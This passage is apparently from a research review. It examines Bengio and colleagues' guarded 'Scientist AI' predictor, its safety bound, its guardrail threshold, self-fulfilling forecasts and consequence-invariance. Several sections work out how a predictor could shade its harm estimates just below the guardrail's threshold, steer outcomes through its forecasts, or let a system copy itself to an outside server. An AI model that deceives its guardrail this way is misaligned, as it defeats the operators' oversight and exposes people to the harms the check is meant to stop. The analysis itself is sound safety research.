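In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) instead study an agent that asks a mentor for help when its situation is too far from any it has seen, according to a measure of similarity between situations. They prove that the share of steps on which it asks and its average shortfall in reward relative to the mentor both tend to zero, even if some mistakes are irreversible. The guarantee weakens quickly as situations become more complex. If it takes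 ten numbers to describe a situation, halving the bound on the average shortfall requires about four million times as many steps.

This method still relies on a known set of candidate policies and assumes that knowledge carries over between similar situations. The agent asks when a situation is unfamiliar, so disagreement over the odds in a familiar situation would not by itself lead it to ask.

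## Whether serious harm needs many coordinated deviations

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues accept that a trained predictor will sometimes depart from the honest forecast. They argue that serious harm takes many coordinated departures, and that training is very unlikely to produce such a pattern by accident. If they are right, it matters less that a single departure from a hedged forecast adds almost no loss.

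### How the proposed predictor works

The predictor takes a statement in ordinary language, with some context, and returns the probability that it is true. Its training data separates facts from claims. Measurements and proved theorems are recorded as facts, while almost everything people write is recorded as an event, such as "this author wrote that the Earth is flat". The predictor learns to explain why people wrote what they did, which requires it to weigh unobserved facts, such as whether the Earth really is flat. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from the nonprofit that Bengio co-leads, presents this as a way to learn from human text without acquiring human goals.

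The training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a broad prior and a fixed set of data. The training loss is zero only if every answer equals the posterior's, so it measures excess loss, with the entropy already subtracted.

Ordinary software around the predictor, called the *scaffold*, releases or withholds its answers. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor gives a probability of 55%. The scaffold then runs a check, called the *guardrail*, by querying the same predictor for the probability of harm if this figure is released. The result is 30%, so the scaffold returns no prediction. In the formal version, the guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set threshold, compared with withholding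 it.

Bengio and colleagues' approach can also identify hedges that come from limited computation. A claim like "the posterior probability of rain is between 90% and 95%" is either true or false, so a predictor with unlimited computing power would be certain about it. Any hedging on such a claim reflects calculations the predictor has not done. An honest predictor would answer 50% both for "heads" on a fair coin and for "the total is odd" on the torn till receipt. But it would be nearly certain that the posterior is close to 50% for the coin and that it is not for the receipt, because the prices determine the total.

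Bengio and colleagues' main accuracy guarantee concerns confident errors. A predictor makes a confident error at level ρ if it gives one side a probability below ρ/2 while the posterior gives it more than ρ. They assume that the predictor converges to the posterior on nearly all queries, and show that confident errors then become rare. But a predictor can move an honest 50% to anything between 25% and 75% without making a confident error at any level. The guarantee also allows the selective silence described earlier, since an answer of "unknown" is never confident.

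### The bound and its two factors

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor *dangerous* if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a chosen harm by more than a set limit, compared with releasing nothing. This limit applies to the whole deployment, whereas the guardrail's threshold applies to one answer.

They then sort all possible predictors into *loss bands*. Each band contains the predictors whose loss falls within the same narrow range. Two quantities describe how common dangerous predictors are:

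- **R_shell** is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, when the predictors come from the random settings with which training starts.
- **C_bad** is a limit on how many times larger training can make that share, in any band and at any step.

Theorem 5.26 states that, at every step of training,

probability that the predictor is dangerous ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Within each band, the dangerous share during training is at most C_bad times the starting share, and the starting share is at most R_shell. Averaging over the bands therefore shows that the overall probability of a dangerous predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell. For example, if one random predictor in a billion is dangerous in the worst band, and training makes dangerous predictors at most 1,000 times as common, this probability is at most one in a million.

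The theorem requires C_bad to be finite, but not small. If training raised a share of one in a billion to 100%, C_bad would be a billion and the bound would be 100%. The safety case therefore depends on how large the two factors are, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either one directly.

| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| The probability of a dangerous predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell | Proved, if C_bad is finite and training reaches only predictors that the starting distribution allows |
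| Dangerous predictors are rare in every loss band | Argued informally, not established for any specific harm |
| Training does not make them much more common | Argued informally |
| The honest posterior, behind the guardrail, stays within the harm limit | Assumed |
| With enough computing power, the predictor comes close to the posterior on nearly all queries | Assumed |

To show why R_shell might be tiny, Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Severely harming 100 users might take 100 turns with each, and the guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 turns as safe. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence.

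### Why rarity is not enough

The idea goes back to a talk by Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, which used the board game Go. If about one move in 100 is good and a game takes about 100 moves, random play finds a winning line with a probability of about 10⁻²⁰⁰. Training still produces programs that win at Go, because it uses wins and losses to identify which changes help. The accurate predictors that training is meant to find are also extremely rare at the start. Random guessing has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰ of answering 10,000 yes-or-no questions correctly.

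Rarity therefore protects people only if no training signal leads towards danger. This is why Bengio and colleagues forbid rewarding an answer for its consequences. Loss bands deal with the remaining signal, accuracy, by comparing only predictors that are about equally accurate. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio described the result as protection against anything a randomly initialised network could do only by extraordinary luck.

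Training can still favour some predictors over others with the same loss, because neural networks learn some patterns more easily. A set of 10,000 coordinated errors may be easy to learn if one rule produces them all. In Cohen and colleagues' argument about switching twins, a short addition to a program changed its behaviour at every later step. If training favoured short rules as strongly as Solomonoff's prior does, a harmful pattern that took 30 extra bits to describe would have a share of about one in a billion instead of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

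A single fault can cause many coordinated errors even if the predictor has no hidden aim. Suppose one predictor in a million within a band mistakes a certain style of manipulation for friendliness, and so makes all 10,000 of the chatbot errors. Then at least one in a million predictors in the band is dangerous, no matter how unlikely the same errors would be if they were independent. Bengio and colleagues agree that such a systematic misreading would be dangerous, but they expect it to conflict with paraphrases, translations and contradictions elsewhere in the data, which would raise the predictor's loss.

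### When each departure adds little loss

An appendix to the paper gives a more detailed bound for a single band. The probability that a predictor in the band is dangerous is at most

exp(corrections − rarity).

The rarity term measures how unusual a harmful pattern is among evenly spread predictors with the same loss. The corrections account for three reasons the pattern could be more common than that: training may respond to features that happen to correlate with danger, the starting settings may favour the pattern, and there may be many different harmful patterns.

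In the simplest version, the predictors in a band form a sphere around the posterior, all at the same distance but in different directions. Suppose there are a million independent directions in which a predictor can depart from the posterior, and 10,000 of them matter for the harm. A random predictor has about 1% of its squared distance in those directions, and a dangerous one needs more. Near its minimum, loss grows with the square of the departure, so this percentage is also the share of the predictor's total loss that the harmful pattern takes up. The formula in the appendix then gives these limits, before any corrections:

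| Share of total loss the harmful pattern needs | Largest possible share of dangerous predictors |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10⁻³¹⁰⁰⁰ |
| 2.5% | 10⁻¹⁷⁰⁰ |
| 1.1% | one in 42 billion |
| 1% or less | no limit |

The rarity claim weakens when departures add little loss. If a harmful plan can work with departures half as large, the share of loss it needs falls to a quarter of its previous value, as in the first two rows. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the rarity term can collapse if harmful departures lie in directions where the loss hardly changes. Hedged forecasts provide such directions, because a small shift in probability adds the least loss there.

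The corrections also matter more in these cases. Bengio and colleagues expect them to grow with the number of harm-relevant directions rather than the far larger total number of directions. In the second row, corrections of just over 0.4 nats for each of the 10,000 directions would cancel the rarity term.

The sphere model counts only the size of the harmful departures. It leaves out a requirement that favours their argument, which is that the departures must all understate the risk. If the directions were independent, the probability of this alone would be about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰, even in the last row of the table. This rarity does not depend on how much loss each departure adds, but it does require independence, so a single rule or shared fault would remove it.

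Better training also helps. Once a predictor's total loss is less than the harmful pattern would add, the predictor can't contain the pattern. But the loss may have to be extremely low, because the training loss is an average over a huge number of queries. Suppose safety queries receive 1% of the training weight, spread evenly over a million of them. Understating a 30% risk as 0.1% on one of these queries adds 1.46 nats to the expected loss on that query, but ten thousand such errors add only 0.00015 nats to the average.

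### Harm estimates near the guardrail's threshold

In the interview, Bengio expected that if the system is unsure about harm, it will hedge and the guardrail will probably reject the request. This works when the predictor is unsure what releasing an answer would do. Suppose the risk of harm is 1% if the answer stays private, and releasing it is equally likely to leave the risk at 1% or raise it to 10%. The honest estimate of the risk after release is 5.5%, which raises the log-odds by 1.75. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.1 on that increase would withhold the answer.

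But the formal guardrail uses the difference between two estimates. A predictor that can't estimate the effects of a release might give 50% for both. The estimated increase is then zero, and the guardrail releases the answer.

A partly trained predictor could fail this way on every query. If it had learned ordinary facts but not how its own answers affect the world, it would predict the same risk whether or not an answer was released. It could then answer the toxin question accurately without ever triggering the guardrail. This one missing skill would cause all the errors, without any hidden aim. If ordinary facts are easier to learn than the effects of releasing answers, training might often pass through this state, and C_bad would be very large.

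Bengio and colleagues suggest that starting with forecasts near 50% makes dangerous underestimates less likely, because an underestimate means giving harm a low probability. This is true for a guardrail that checks the level of risk but not for one that checks the difference, though operators could check both. Bengio and colleagues also require training to give safety queries a minimum weight, which should shorten any period in which the skill is missing.

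The same rule allows larger increases where the existing risk is uncertain. With a threshold of 0.1, an answer can add up to 2.5 percentage points to a risk of 50%, but only about 0.01 points to a risk of 0.1%.

When the honest estimate is close to the threshold, a tiny shift changes the decision. Suppose the risk is 50% without release and 52.6% with it, an increase of 0.104 in log-odds, so the guardrail should withhold the answer. If the predictor instead reports 52.4%, the increase is 0.096 and the guardrail releases the answer. This shift adds 0.000008 nats of expected loss, so the budget of 6.9 nats would allow about 860,000 of them.

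Each change achieves little, though, because an honest guardrail would release another answer that is almost as risky. The greater danger near the threshold is that acceptable risks accumulate. If the effects added up, ten answers just below the threshold would multiply the odds of harm by about 2.7, even with a perfectly honest predictor. Bengio and colleagues therefore have to assume that the honest posterior stays within the limit for the whole deployment. They suggest a scaffold could keep a running risk budget.

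A safety margin makes deception near the threshold harder. If operators set the threshold 0.5 below the increase they can tolerate, a predictor must understate the log-odds by at least 0.5 to get an intolerable answer released. At a risk of 50%, this adds about 0.03 nats of loss per answer, so 6.9 nats of added loss allow about 220 such answers. At a risk of one in 1,000, they allow about 65,000, because understating rare risks adds little loss. The margin therefore protects better when the honest estimate of harm is hedged than when it is confidently low.

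### Harms that one error can cause

Bengio and colleagues exclude harms that a single mistaken prediction is likely to cause, and LawZero says its argument does not cover the risk of one-off honest mistakes. The theorem still holds for these harms, but R_shell is no longer tiny. If 1% of the predictors in some band would make the mistake that causes the harm, the bound can't be lower than 1%.

In the earlier dam example, one false answer that understates the risk is enough to cause serious harm, because it reverses the operators' decision. One answer is also enough in the toxin example if it gives the user all they need. The paper's examples of harms in scope include an AI system escaping human oversight and one actor gaining too much money or power. Many versions of these would need a long series of misjudgements. But a guardrail that wrongly approved a single command could let a system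 copy itself to an outside server, so the type of harm alone doesn't determine how many errors it takes.

The paper also includes harms that need only a few very large errors. Such errors may be rare among random predictors, but they barely raise the average loss. With the training weights used above, understating one 30% risk as 0.1% raises the average loss by about 0.000000015 nats.

All these cases measure harm by the honest posterior's estimate, because the definition of a dangerous predictor does. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a forum post about Bengio's earlier paper *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, objects that the earlier guarantee depends on realizability, the assumption that the true theory is among the hypotheses. Checking this assumption would require showing that the system's model of the world is good enough, which is much of the safety problem itself.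 The proof of Theorem 5.26 does not use realizability, but the definition of a dangerous predictor raises the same problem. If the posterior misjudges what causes harm, a predictor can count as safe and still be harmful in practice.

Published criticism seems to concern earlier versions of the programme, not this theorem. Bengio and colleagues propose testing their claim that R_shell is small by searching narrow loss bands for dangerous predictors. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none would not confirm it. Sampling is also difficult in the bands that matter most, because random networks almost never have a loss as low as a trained one's. Bengio and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from statistical physics that estimate how common such rare states are.

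### Forecasts that make themselves true

Some forecasts affect the outcome they describe. In the interview, Bengio gave the example of a trusted AI whose election forecast persuades people to vote for the predicted winner, so the forecast comes true whichever candidate it names.

Example 5.6 in the paper reduces this problem to a marker on a number line that moves one step left or right at a time. The probability of a step to the right equals the released forecast, as long as the forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4. A predictor could forecast 3/4 when the marker is to the left of some target, 1/4 when it is to the right, and 1/2 when it is at the target. These forecasts would be perfectly calibrated, and in the long run the marker would spend 78% of its time within one step of the target. If the predictor always forecast 1/2 instead, the marker would typically be about 100 steps from its start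 after 10,000 steps.

The data penalty is zero for all of these forecasts, because the outcomes occur with whatever probability is forecast. But the expected log loss is 0.56 nats per step at a forecast of 1/4 or 3/4, and 0.69 at 1/2. A training process that rewarded low loss on outcomes its own forecasts had influenced would therefore favour pushing the marker rather than leaving it alone. It would favour both directions equally.

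A Bayesian mixture that kept learning from such outcomes would offer little protection. Suppose an honest hypothesis always forecasts 1/2, a steering hypothesis always forecasts 3/4, and the mixture releases their weighted average. Because the outcomes follow the mixture's own forecast, Bayes' rule keeps the expected posterior weight of each hypothesis the same at every step. Over time, one of the two ends up with almost all the weight. The probability that this is the steering hypothesis equals its starting weight, which is 50% at even odds. If outside data followed the honest forecast instead, the steering hypothesis would typically go from even odds to 1,000 to 1 against in about 48 steps.

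Bengio and colleagues avoid this feedback by training on a fixed dataset. They also have the predictor answer conditional questions that each have one correct answer, such as "if the released forecast is 3/4, how likely is a step to the right?" When several forecasts would come true if released, the scaffold chooses among them by an explicit, auditable rule, such as picking the one with the lowest estimated risk of harm. If none would, it can release the one that comes closest. Somebody still has to decide where the marker should go, but that decision is no longer hidden inside the predictor.

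### What consequence-invariance rules out

Bengio and colleagues express the predictor's lack of preference among futures as a symmetry. They consider every way of swapping possible futures that leaves the past unchanged and preserves all prior probabilities. For example, a swap might exchange heads and tails in every future coin toss. A predictor is *consequence-invariant* if it gives the same probability to a statement about the future as to its swapped counterpart. They prove that the honest posterior has this property.

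In the marker example, one such swap is a mirror reflection that exchanges left and right. A consequence-invariant predictor must then treat positions on either side of zero as mirror images. If it forecasts a step to the right with probability 3/4 at −5, it must forecast one with probability 1/4 at +5. The symmetry therefore prevents it from steering towards +10 from everywhere, since that would require pushing right at both positions. The argument assumes that all released forecasts are equally likely under the prior, because otherwise the reflection would not preserve the prior probabilities.

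One of the two limits Bengio and colleagues admit is that the symmetry doesn't protect a target that the swap leaves in place. A predictor can steer the marker towards zero without breaking the symmetry, because the pushes from the left and the right mirror each other. For the same reason, it can push the marker away from zero on both sides. If the harm is that the marker gets ten steps from zero in either direction, the predictor can cause this in 18.5 steps on average, compared with 100 at a constant forecast of 1/2.

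Protection is also limited because it depends on how many distinct counterparts a harmful event has, and on whether the predictor's language can describe them. The paper doesn't analyse this. Coin tosses have obvious counterparts, but an AI system copying itself to an outside server has no clear counterpart that is equally likely and otherwise alike.

The number of counterparts matters because Bengio and colleagues require only the training process to be symmetric, and they expect individual predictors to break the symmetry through ordinary errors. If training and its random starting point are both symmetric, a predictor that steers towards one event is no more likely than one that steers towards any of its counterparts. Suppose a marker can sit at any of 1,000 interchangeable positions on a circle. The chance that training produces a predictor that reliably steers the marker to one particular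 position is then at most one in 1,000, even if every trained predictor steers it somewhere. This is strong protection if only one position is harmful, but it becomes weak if half of them are.

Bengio and colleagues call symmetric training a strong requirement that is hard to test from outside. Real networks may not meet it because they process statements as strings of words. Swapping two futures can turn a short, familiar sentence into a long, unusual one, which a network may learn differently.

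The symmetry constrains a predictor most when it hedges because of chance, since the swaps can exchange future coin tosses. It doesn't constrain the predictor when the past has already settled the answer and the predictor hedges because it lacks information or computing power. No allowed swap can change whether the total on the torn receipt is odd, or which of the sealed devices are faulty. A predictor could therefore favour one factory in its answers about existing faults without violating consequence-invariance.
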